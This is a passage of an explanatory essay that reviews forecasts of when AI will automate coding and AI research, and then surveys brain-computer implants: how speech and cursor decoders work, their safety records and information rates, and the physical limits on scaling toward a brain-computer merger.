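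That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve will turn upwards. A commenter on the December model also objected that if horizons shoot up because long tasks need little more skill than medium ones, the rise reflects METR's way of measuring, and an AI that could replace a coding staff may be no closer. The modellers replied that a very long horizon would itself be good evidence that an AI could replace the staff.

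The December model fixed some of the faults. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the change came from lowering the estimated effect of partly automated research. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of discoveries, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. New parameter estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments each added about a year. Most of the five-year change therefore came from better modelling rather than from AI's actual progress.

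### Forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

Members of the group adjust the model's output by judgement, and these are their adjusted medians:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Turn of 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Turn of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
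| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The *AI 2027* scenario had earlier dates than either of the first medians because its writers chose what seemed most likely at each step. A superhuman coder appears in March 2027. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that human researchers would most likely need another four years to build a superhuman researcher, but that the coder makes progress five times as fast, which cuts the wait to less than ten months. Such a scenario tends to finish too early. If each of ten stages will probably take a month but might take six, at least one will probably overrun. The scenario's details are also improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving its account of the AIs' goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

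The public came to know the December model as a forecast of superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described it. The project's website then showed a single run with all of Lifland's settings at their medians, and several newspapers mistook it for Kokotajlo's view. Nobody in the group had chosen 2034 as a median. Lifland expected even TED-AI, an easier milestone than superintelligence, slightly later than 2034, and Kokotajlo expected it about three years earlier.

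The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives METR's faster trend as one reason. Kokotajlo had also cut his required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

By August the group had found a way to reduce its dependence on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated programmers' uplift instead. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 keeps doubling:

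months to wait = D × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time D at five months. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one of his numbers at a time has these effects:

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
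| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | Early 2030 |

The dates spread over about two years instead of twenty, which is a real improvement, but the inputs are still uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another released about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened that to three and a half months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was unusually strong. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

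The full model can also use AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. This is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the settings for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed what they already thought, though they tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results.

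The forecasters used the same methods but still disagreed widely in August. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Before August, some members of the group had allowed for a government slowdown and others had not. From then on, they all assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically possible, so part of any change from the earlier dates may be due to this new assumption.

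### The forecast of November 2026

In August the group had judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put that measure five months ahead of the scenario. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues all moved the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They had calculated dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

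| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research done by AI | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

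The simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early, since several rely on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed or on Anthropic's models' ratings of their own contribution. Because the methods share so much evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

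### Keeping only the runs that fit

The forecasters got the February date by conditioning the model on what METR had found. The model runs many simulations, each with its own randomly drawn values for the uncertain parameters. To condition on an observation, the forecasters discard every simulation that doesn't match it and take the date from the rest.

Even Kokotajlo's version had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 out of 10,000 simulations would have reached it. In most of those runs, AI's research taste was already high, typically as good as a median human researcher's by September, so AI goes on to automate research very quickly.

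If the model is basically right, filtering its runs is the correct way to learn from a surprise. But an observation that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 90% sure of the model, which gave the acceleration a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on some cause outside the model that gave it a 40% chance. The model then has a weight of 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%, and the outside cause has a weight of 0.1 × 40% = 4%. The forecaster should now think it slightly more likely than not that an outside cause was responsible, and the filtered runs contain no information about what would happen next in that case.

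Filtering on 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration had been as low as 1.3. Anyone who had good reason to think 1.7 unlikely should suspect that this rough estimate is somewhat too high. Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, pushes the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in a typical surviving run.

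Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They didn't adopt February 2027 as their own forecast. The simple extrapolations would support a date in 2027 even without that result. The blogger Zvi, who thinks the group's change was in the right direction, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Objections to the November dates

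Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that part of the acceleration has a cause not included in the model. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as many of these chips as expected from the trend, its overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli therefore expects chips for experiments to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

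Tadepalli earlier showed that AI alone could account for the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times as fast, but now finds that figure not credible. In the model behind it, as in the AI Futures Project's, a company's speed rises only with the square root of its headcount. Making everyone seven times as fast is therefore worth as much as 49 times the staff, and Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies that the latest AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast as GPT-5.2 did. That is far below seven, although the two companies may differ and GPT-5.2 already helped somewhat.

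Google's recovery also puzzles Tadepalli. If the best internal models were already driving progress, OpenAI and Anthropic should have widened their lead, but Google's Gemini 4 models caught up with their models on public benchmarks in the autumn. This is weaker evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic may still be well ahead with models they haven't released.

The objection that matters most for the date of superintelligence concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 75%, and the chance of TED-AI by then is 50%, the middle of the group's range. In two out of three cases where the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027, TED-AI would then have to follow before the year ends, and on most of the simple extrapolations it would have six months or less. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment has no bearing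 on this step. People who expect the step to be slow for lack of data from other fields have no reason to change their minds because of a measurement of how fast Anthropic improves its models.

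## What brain-computer interfaces do in people today

Few people have an implanted brain-computer interface. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a review that counted 67 people who received long-term implants in trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink has since implanted more than 30 others, and other groups a few more, so the total is probably a little over 100. Another review, with broader criteria, had already counted 214 people.

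The best known of them is Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient. An accident in 2016 paralysed him from the neck down, and for eight years he operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant lets him move a cursor without the stick. Ashlee Vance, in a profile for *LIFE*, calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", but a medical implant like his is the most modest of the four kinds of merger.

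### From firing neurons to words on a screen

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one system in unusual detail. Its user, known as T15, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Few people can understand his speech, but the neurons that would produce it still fire when he tries to talk. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes among them. The system then works like this:

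1. Each electrode, a needle 1.5 millimetres long, measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. When a neuron close by fires, the voltage briefly dips.
2. Software filters the signal and calculates two features for each electrode. One is how often the voltage dips past a threshold, set at 4.5 times its typical size, and the other is the signal's power at the frequencies where firing shows up. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
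3. A neural network called the decoder converts those numbers, every 80 milliseconds, into a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English and for silence.
4. Language models find the likeliest words for that series of sounds, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of T15's old voice can read them aloud.

In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, Matthew Willsey, a neurosurgeon who has implanted a similar device, compares the process to dictating a message to a phone, except that the software analyses neural activity instead of sound.

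To train the decoder, researchers need recordings for which they know what the person was trying to say. T15 read sentences from a screen, and the team later added sentences from his own conversations that he had marked as correct. His signals drift over time, so the software keeps retraining itself while he talks. To train the cursor decoder, he imagines moving his hand towards targets. With the latest version, he can control the cursor after less than a minute of this on a new day.

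Users also learn with practice. T15 began by trying to speak aloud, then found it less tiring to mouth the words silently, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. Neuralink's participants start by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's publications.

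Future users may need less training. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink took a cursor model built for one participant, kept 99% of it unchanged, and found that it worked better for a second participant than that person's own decoder. This is a single transfer between two people, but it suggests that different brains represent movement similarly enough for one person's decoder to work for another.

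Some of the accuracy comes from the language model, which fills gaps with what people usually say. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (2025), a Chinese team decoded Mandarin sentences at about 50 characters a minute. With neural signals alone, 61.5% of the characters were correct, and a language model raised that to 73.1%. The language model presumably helps least when someone wants to say something unusual.

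The electrodes in these systems mostly pick up attempts to move, including attempts to speak, so they don't give a computer access to a person's thoughts in general. Imagined speech comes closest to an exception. The start-up Paradromics says its implant also works when its first participant only imagines speaking, and that it can detect words she hears.

### In the cortex, on its surface or in a vein

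Surgeons can lay electrodes on the brain's surface, thread them through a blood vessel, or insert them into the cortex, where they record the most detailed signal.

| | In the cortex | On the surface | In a vein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | BrainGate, Neuralink, Paradromics | Utrecht, Precision Neuroscience | Synchron |
| What it records | Firing of nearby neurons | Combined activity of many neurons | Combined activity, through the vein wall |
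| How it gets there | Through the skull and into the brain | Through the skull | By catheter, through the neck |
| Main risks | Bleeding, infection, scarring that weakens the signal | Bleeding, infection | Clots or narrowing of the vein |

Early implants in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial, had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's implant has 1,024. The first version of Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, had 16. According to *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians, the tube expands inside a large vein beside the motor cortex, and a lead runs from it to a receiver under the skin of the chest.

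The vein route avoids opening the skull, which *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) describes as a large advantage, especially for frail patients, but it records less detail. 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports an average signal bandwidth of 233 hertz for the Stentrode. Card and colleagues discard everything below 250 hertz, because the firing of individual neurons shows up above that frequency. The two devices therefore use almost entirely different parts of the brain's electrical activity, and better software can't recover firing that never reached the Stentrode's electrodes.

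For surface electrodes, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (2026) puts the risk of infection at 1–3% and of bleeding that causes symptoms at 0–4%. Xing and colleagues caution that surgeons know about such risks mostly from treating epilepsy patients, who have the electrodes for a short time. Xing and colleagues don't think anyone can yet say which of the three positions is safest.

### Who has an implant

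| Group | People | Condition | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 by November 2026 | Mainly spinal cord injury and ALS | Up to nearly three years |
| Synchron, first version | 10 | Paralysis, including from ALS | Up to more than five years |
| Paradromics | First of a planned 10 | Primary lateral sclerosis | Since June 2026 |
| BrainGate | 14 by 2021 | Paralysis from injury, stroke or ALS | 872 days on average |
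| Utrecht | 1 long-term user | ALS | 7.5 years |

Neuralink has grown fastest, from 3 participants at the end of 2024 to 19 a year later, by the unofficial count in ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*. Its participants use the implant heavily. Arbaugh alone had recorded more than 9,000 hours by October 2026, an average of over nine hours a day. On 25 November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial, the larger study the agency requires before a company can sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices with the implant and whether it stays safe and reliable. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) notes that Neuralink has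 not disclosed how many people will take part or for how long, and that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

Two weeks earlier, Synchron had stopped recruiting for trials of the second version of its implant because the lead that carries signals from the stent performed poorly, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Some participants already had the new device. Synchron says it found no safety problem and that the FDA did not order the pause. A wiring fault like this has little to do with neuroscience, but it can still delay a trial for months.

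Entrepreneur's *She Couldn't Speak* reports that Paradromics put its first long-term implant into a 68-year-old woman in Michigan, who has since talked to her grandchildren by phone. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin array that lies on the brain's surface, but according to the blog Live in the Future, its US clearance allows it to stay implanted for no more than 30 days. That is long enough to map a patient's brain around the time of an operation but far too short for the patient to come to rely on the device.

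These numbers are smaller than the number of publications suggests. Of the 112 studies of movement implants in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), 71 had a single participant, and the same person often appears in several papers. Every group in the table recruited people with a serious illness or injury and tried to restore some of the abilities they had lost. None of these trials put an implant into a healthy person, and none tested whether anyone remembers, reasons or learns better with one.

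### What goes wrong

BrainGate has the most complete safety record. Xing and colleagues report that its 14 participants had 68 device-related problems over 12,203 days, or about two per person per year. Six were serious, or one every five and a half years of use. About half were skin irritation, mostly around the metal connector that passes through the scalp. Nobody had an infection inside the skull that needed hospital treatment. Two people with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they had missed or stopped preventive medicine.

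Neuralink's implant has no connector through the skin, but its threads can come loose. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, many of them pulled out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. He said that about 85% of the threads had come out and that his brain had shifted up to three times as far as the company expected, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Neuralink rewrote the software that interprets the signals instead of operating again, and Arbaugh said the device then worked better than before. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes were giving signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

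Neuralink says that it then changed its methods, that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious adverse event caused by the device. A person can evidently lose most of an implant's threads without that counting as a serious adverse event.

Synchron's safety record is good but short. Four people in its first trial went a year without a blocked or clotted vein, and their electrodes moved by less than half a millimetre on average. They had eight mild problems, mostly bruising. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that none of the six participants in the second trial had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels within a year. The two trials included only ten people, so a complication that affects one patient in ten would have about a one-in-three chance (0.9¹⁰) of not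 appearing in either.

How well brain implants work over decades is unknown. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after roughly three to six years and found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. The Utrecht patient used her surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them she had no other way to start a conversation. She stopped when control became unreliable, although engineers found no fault in the device. Her disease may have changed her brain's signals. A merger intended to be permanent could likewise fail because of changes in the brain before the device itself fails.

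### Speech has become more accurate but not faster

| Study | Electrodes | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early surface system | Surface | 15 | 26% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Cortex | 62 | 24% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Surface | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, speaking aloud | Cortex | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | Cortex | 50 | 3.5% |

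The first row comes from *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of earlier work. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) then reported roughly four times the speed. The system got 9% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 24% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The same year, Metzger's team used surface electrodes to decode text, a synthetic voice and an avatar's facial movements for a person with severe paralysis. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives both sets of results.

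When a quarter of the words are wrong, a listener has to guess at much of what the speaker means. Card's team solved most of that problem in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), which reported 97.5% of words correct over more than eight months. That participant was also T15, so the most accurate results of 2024 and 2026 both come from the same man, and nobody knows how typical he is.

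The most important part of the 2026 study is T15's use of the system outside the tests. Over 19 months, he used it at home for about 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences, totaling two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 7 when a trained interpreter worked out what he was saying. At his average speed with the implant, two million words represent about 580 hours of talking, so for most of the 3,800 hours he was listening, resting or using the computer.

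Accuracy was lower in conversation than in the tests. T15 rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13% by hand and called 26% mostly right. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors fell at random, getting 53% of sentences exactly right would mean getting about 94% of words right, compared with 99% in the best tests.

The equipment is also cumbersome. Wires run from his skull to four computers on a trolley, a carer needs about 20 minutes to set it up each day, and he can't take it out of the house. Neuralink and Paradromics have wireless implants that avoid this, but they have published much less about how well their speech systems work.

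Neuralink has also connected its speech system to Grok, Musk's AI model. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant who phoned his wife through the implant and gives commands to a Grok agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. According to the article, these were prototypes tried by one person, and the company has published no figures for speed, accuracy or reliability. Grok receives ordinary commands in words, as it would from someone at a keyboard, although the headline describes a human brain joined to AI.

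### Cursors and bits per second

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up at random, the person clicks on it, and another lights up. The usual score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A click on a grid of 14 by 14 squares is worth 7.6 bits, because the person has picked one square out of 196. T15 scored 2.9 bits per second, or about one correct click every 2.6 seconds.

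That is within the range of 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second that academic teams reported in 2017. ElonX lists higher personal records for six of Neuralink's first 19 participants, from 4.9 to 10.4 bits per second. According to Neuralink, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. Comparing the participants' best scores with other people's average somewhat favors the implant, but some participants can evidently move a cursor about as well as able-bodied people can.

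Arbaugh's record is 9.5. He probably set it after the threads came loose. If so, and if his estimate of the loss was right, he matched a computer mouse with only about 150 working electrodes. More electrodes may therefore not help much with this task, because the limit could be how fast a person can find a lit square and decide to click.

An implant is sometimes slower than an eye tracker, a camera that follows the user's gaze and requires no surgery. T15 has both. With small squares, his implant reached 2.9 bits per second and the eye tracker 0.8. With larger squares, the eye tracker reached 2.6 and the implant 1.7.

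The same kind of signal can control machines. Neuralink is running a trial with a robotic arm, and in July 2026 it released a video of a participant driving a powered wheelchair. 凤凰网's *420亿估值背后* (2026) treats the video as a sign of what is feasible rather than proof that the device is ready for wide medical use.

### The information rate of speech

To see how close implants come to beating talking and typing, as a merger would require, we need the information rate of language:

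bits per second = words per minute × bits per word / 60

A common estimate is that an English word carries about 6 bits of information. This can be checked against a 1951 experiment in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text one letter at a time. A letter that is easy to guess carries little information, and Shannon estimated the average at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. An English word is about 5.5 characters long, counting the space, so it carries between 3.3 and 7.2 bits. Six is therefore reasonable, though towards the high end.

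| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| T15's head mouse | 6 | 0.6 |
| Neuralink participants typing with imagined fingers | Up to 40 | 4 |
| T15's speech implant at home | 56 | 5.6 |
| Willett and colleagues' system | 62 | 6.2 |
| Metzger and colleagues' system | 78 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 15 |

According to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* (2024), ordinary speech runs from 90 to 170 words a minute, which is 9 to 17 bits per second at 6 bits per word. A different number of bits per word would change every row by the same factor, so the comparison would stay the same.

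When only correct words are counted, the implants' rates fall to about 4.7 bits per second for Willett's system, 5.9 for Metzger's, and 4.8 for T15's silent speech in the 2026 tests. By this measure, speech implants have stayed at roughly a third of the speed of ordinary talk since 2023, though they have become far more accurate and usable at home. That speed is an enormous gain for someone who could manage only 6 words a minute, but it would slow down a healthy person who used the implant instead of talking.

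The 10 bits per second of Neuralink's best cursor users and T15's 5.6 measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean faster communication. The squares light up at random, so every click carries about 7.6 bits. English is predictable, so each letter carries less information than a random one would. Somebody who could pick characters from a 27-key keyboard at 10 bits per second would write about 23 words a minute, less than half of T15's speed.

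Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, a figure that calls for similar caution. *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability* describes the company's tests in the part of the sheep's brain that handles hearing. The figure seems to measure how well software can tell which sounds an animal has heard. That is useful for judging electrodes, but it doesn't show that a person could decide what to say at anything like that speed.

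### Sending signals into the brain

Speech implants only record brain activity. Researchers can also send signals into the brain by passing small currents through electrodes in the cortex, which makes the person feel or see something that isn't there. The best evidence is for touch. Xing and colleagues describe a study that followed five people for two to ten years and delivered more than 170 million pulses. The person with the longest-lasting implant could still feel touch through it after ten years, although participants needed slightly stronger currents each year on average.

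On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the current had stopped, usually for less than ten seconds and once for about nine and a half minutes. None of these sensations hurt or needed treatment. But participants received 623 hours of stimulation in 27 years of combined use, which is less than four minutes per person per day. A two-way link that ran all day would deliver several hundred times as much, and the study can't establish whether that would be safe.

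Implants for vision are less advanced. Musk says Neuralink's implant for blind people is ready, but according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, nobody has received one and the company has published results only from monkeys. Academic groups have gone a little further. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández's team in Spain reported that a blind volunteer with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex saw points of light and could recognise some letters made from them.

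One device already both reads from and writes to the same person's brain. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulates the brain to help movement recover and also lets the patient control a computer. The stimulation is a treatment and doesn't carry messages from the computer. In the studies of touch and vision, the currents do carry information, but only as simple sensations that the person still has to turn into words or ideas.

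## From present implants to a merger of brain and computer

To get from today's implants to a merger in the strict sense, with a fast two-way link and shared thinking, engineers and doctors would need:

- many more channels, covering much more of the brain
- a way of writing that conveys ideas as well as sensations
- knowledge of how the brain represents thoughts
- years of evidence that the device is safe and keeps working
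- permission to put it into healthy people

Only the first has a long numerical trend behind it, so it is where attempts to date a merger usually start.

### How long a million channels would take

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades. A physics review, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, found much the same pace in the following decade. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) estimated faster growth, with a doubling time of 3.5 years for electrodes and two years for imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that glow when they fire. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

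If this trend continues, the time needed to reach a given number of channels is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, as with METR's trend. Going from the 1,024 channels of Neuralink's implant to a million would take 10 doublings, and reaching one channel for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 26.

| Doubling time | A million channels | One channel per neuron |
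|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 74 years | 195 years |
| 5.6 years | 56 years | 147 years |
| 4.5 years | 45 years | 118 years |
| 3.5 years | 35 years | 92 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 53 years |

Reaching a million channels by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the full merger, would require the number of channels to double every 1.9 years. The two-year rate comes from imaging, which works best in animals such as zebrafish larvae, which have small, transparent brains and neurons that scientists can engineer to glow. Channel counts in human implants have grown more slowly. BrainGate's first participant received 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. That rate is based on only two data points, and companies with billions of dollars may well beat a trend that academic laboratories set on research grants.

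But nobody knows how many channels a merger needs. A million is just a round number, and 86 billion may be far too many. xcorr points out that how much a sample of neurons reveals about the rest is an open question. Arbaugh seems to have matched a computer mouse with about 150 working electrodes, so a small sample evidently reveals enough to move a cursor well. A thousand electrodes in one place may reveal very little about a train of thought across the whole brain, since they cover only one neuron in 84 million if each picks up one neuron.

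Researchers also can't work out what the signals mean just by recording more channels. They could train T15's decoder to recognise speech because they knew which sentence he was trying to say. They have no such labels for a hunch, or for an idea he hasn't yet put into words. People could describe their thoughts afterwards, but the decoder would then learn from those descriptions, which are slow to give and incomplete.

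### Heat, space and data

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Mikhail Shapiro, who later co-founded Merge Labs. They considered three limits:

- **Data.** A mouse has about 75 million neurons. One bit from each, a thousand times a second, is 75 billion bits per second, which they rounded up to 100 billion.
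- **Heat.** Brain tissue can warm by about 2°C for some hours without severe damage. In a mouse's half-gram brain, that allows a device about 40 milliwatts.
- **Space.** The device should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume. They called this figure a first guess.

Dividing the heat limit by the data rate leaves 0.4 trillionths of a joule to sense, process and transmit each bit. Electronics used far more than that. One 96-channel implant gave off almost as much heat per square centimetre as guidelines allow, so a million-channel implant of the same size would have to use about a ten-thousandth of the power per channel. Neuralink has shown that a thousand channels are practical, so improvement is possible, but a million would still be a thousandfold increase.

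Wires would take up too much space for every neuron to have its own channel. Marblestone and colleagues mention an experiment in which monkeys received 704 electrodes, each 50 micrometres thick and reaching about 2.5 millimetres into the cortex. A million wires of that size would take up about five cubic centimetres, or 0.4% of a human brain, which is within the limit if surgeons could spread them out evenly. Eighty-six billion, one for each neuron, would take up 420 litres, or about 350 times the volume of a human brain.

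The data limit is the easiest to relax, because most neurons are silent most of the time. A neuron that fires five times a second produces about 45 bits of information per second instead of 1,000, so a device that compressed its data could send about a twentieth as much. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that every existing method needed to improve by several powers of ten, though they considered infrared light and ultrasound promising for getting data out. Their analysis required a complete recording, and a merger might need much less. But they considered only reading from neurons. Stimulating neurons also takes power, and the current can spread to untargeted cells.

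### Whether people think fast enough to need a faster link

Musk argues for a merger on the grounds that people put out information too slowly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he expected Neuralink users to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. The best rates so far are about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the mind itself works at about 10 bits per second. They count how many distinguishable outcomes a person can choose between, or take in, in a given time:

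| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 characters a second × 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Reading English | Not given | 28–45 |
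| Recognising objects | Not given | 30–50 |

The cube is the strongest case because the record-holder hardly moved while studying it, so slow fingers can't explain the low rate. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The record-holder needed 5.5 seconds to do this, taking in information no faster than a good typist produces it. The eyes and other senses gather about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of it.

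Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having far more in one's head than one can express "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough. They calculate that a person who took in information at that rate nonstop for a century would acquire less than four gigabytes. Musk's megabit link could carry all of it in under nine hours.

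The figure of 10 bits per second is too exact, since the paper's own table runs up to 50. What it leaves out is also disputed. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or trip. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are what Musk wants to speed up.

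Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, has a commercial interest in implants with many channels, but his reply is good. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate is only a few characters long. Likewise, an implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to recover a slow stream of choices. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle also points out that people care about experience as well as choices. A sighted person would not swap vision for a voice describing the room, even if the voice conveyed every fact they would use. This is a strong argument for better medical implants, but it doesn't show that anyone could decide or express things faster.

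Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that implants could bring real gains at first, by bypassing a damaged body and reducing errors, but expects the gains to shrink as the user becomes the slow part. A decoder that could pick up every word as it formed would also pick up words that the user had considered and rejected, or merely read. The user would have to confirm which words to send, and could do so only at the speed of human attention. Predictive software can reduce the number of confirmations, but the more it fills in, the less of the message comes from the user.

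Writing into the brain poses a similar difficulty. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's skill. The pattern of activity in the pianist's cortex fits that pianist's hands, muscles and sense of touch, so it would not work in somebody else without practice, though stimulation might speed up the practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly, and no results in humans settle the question.

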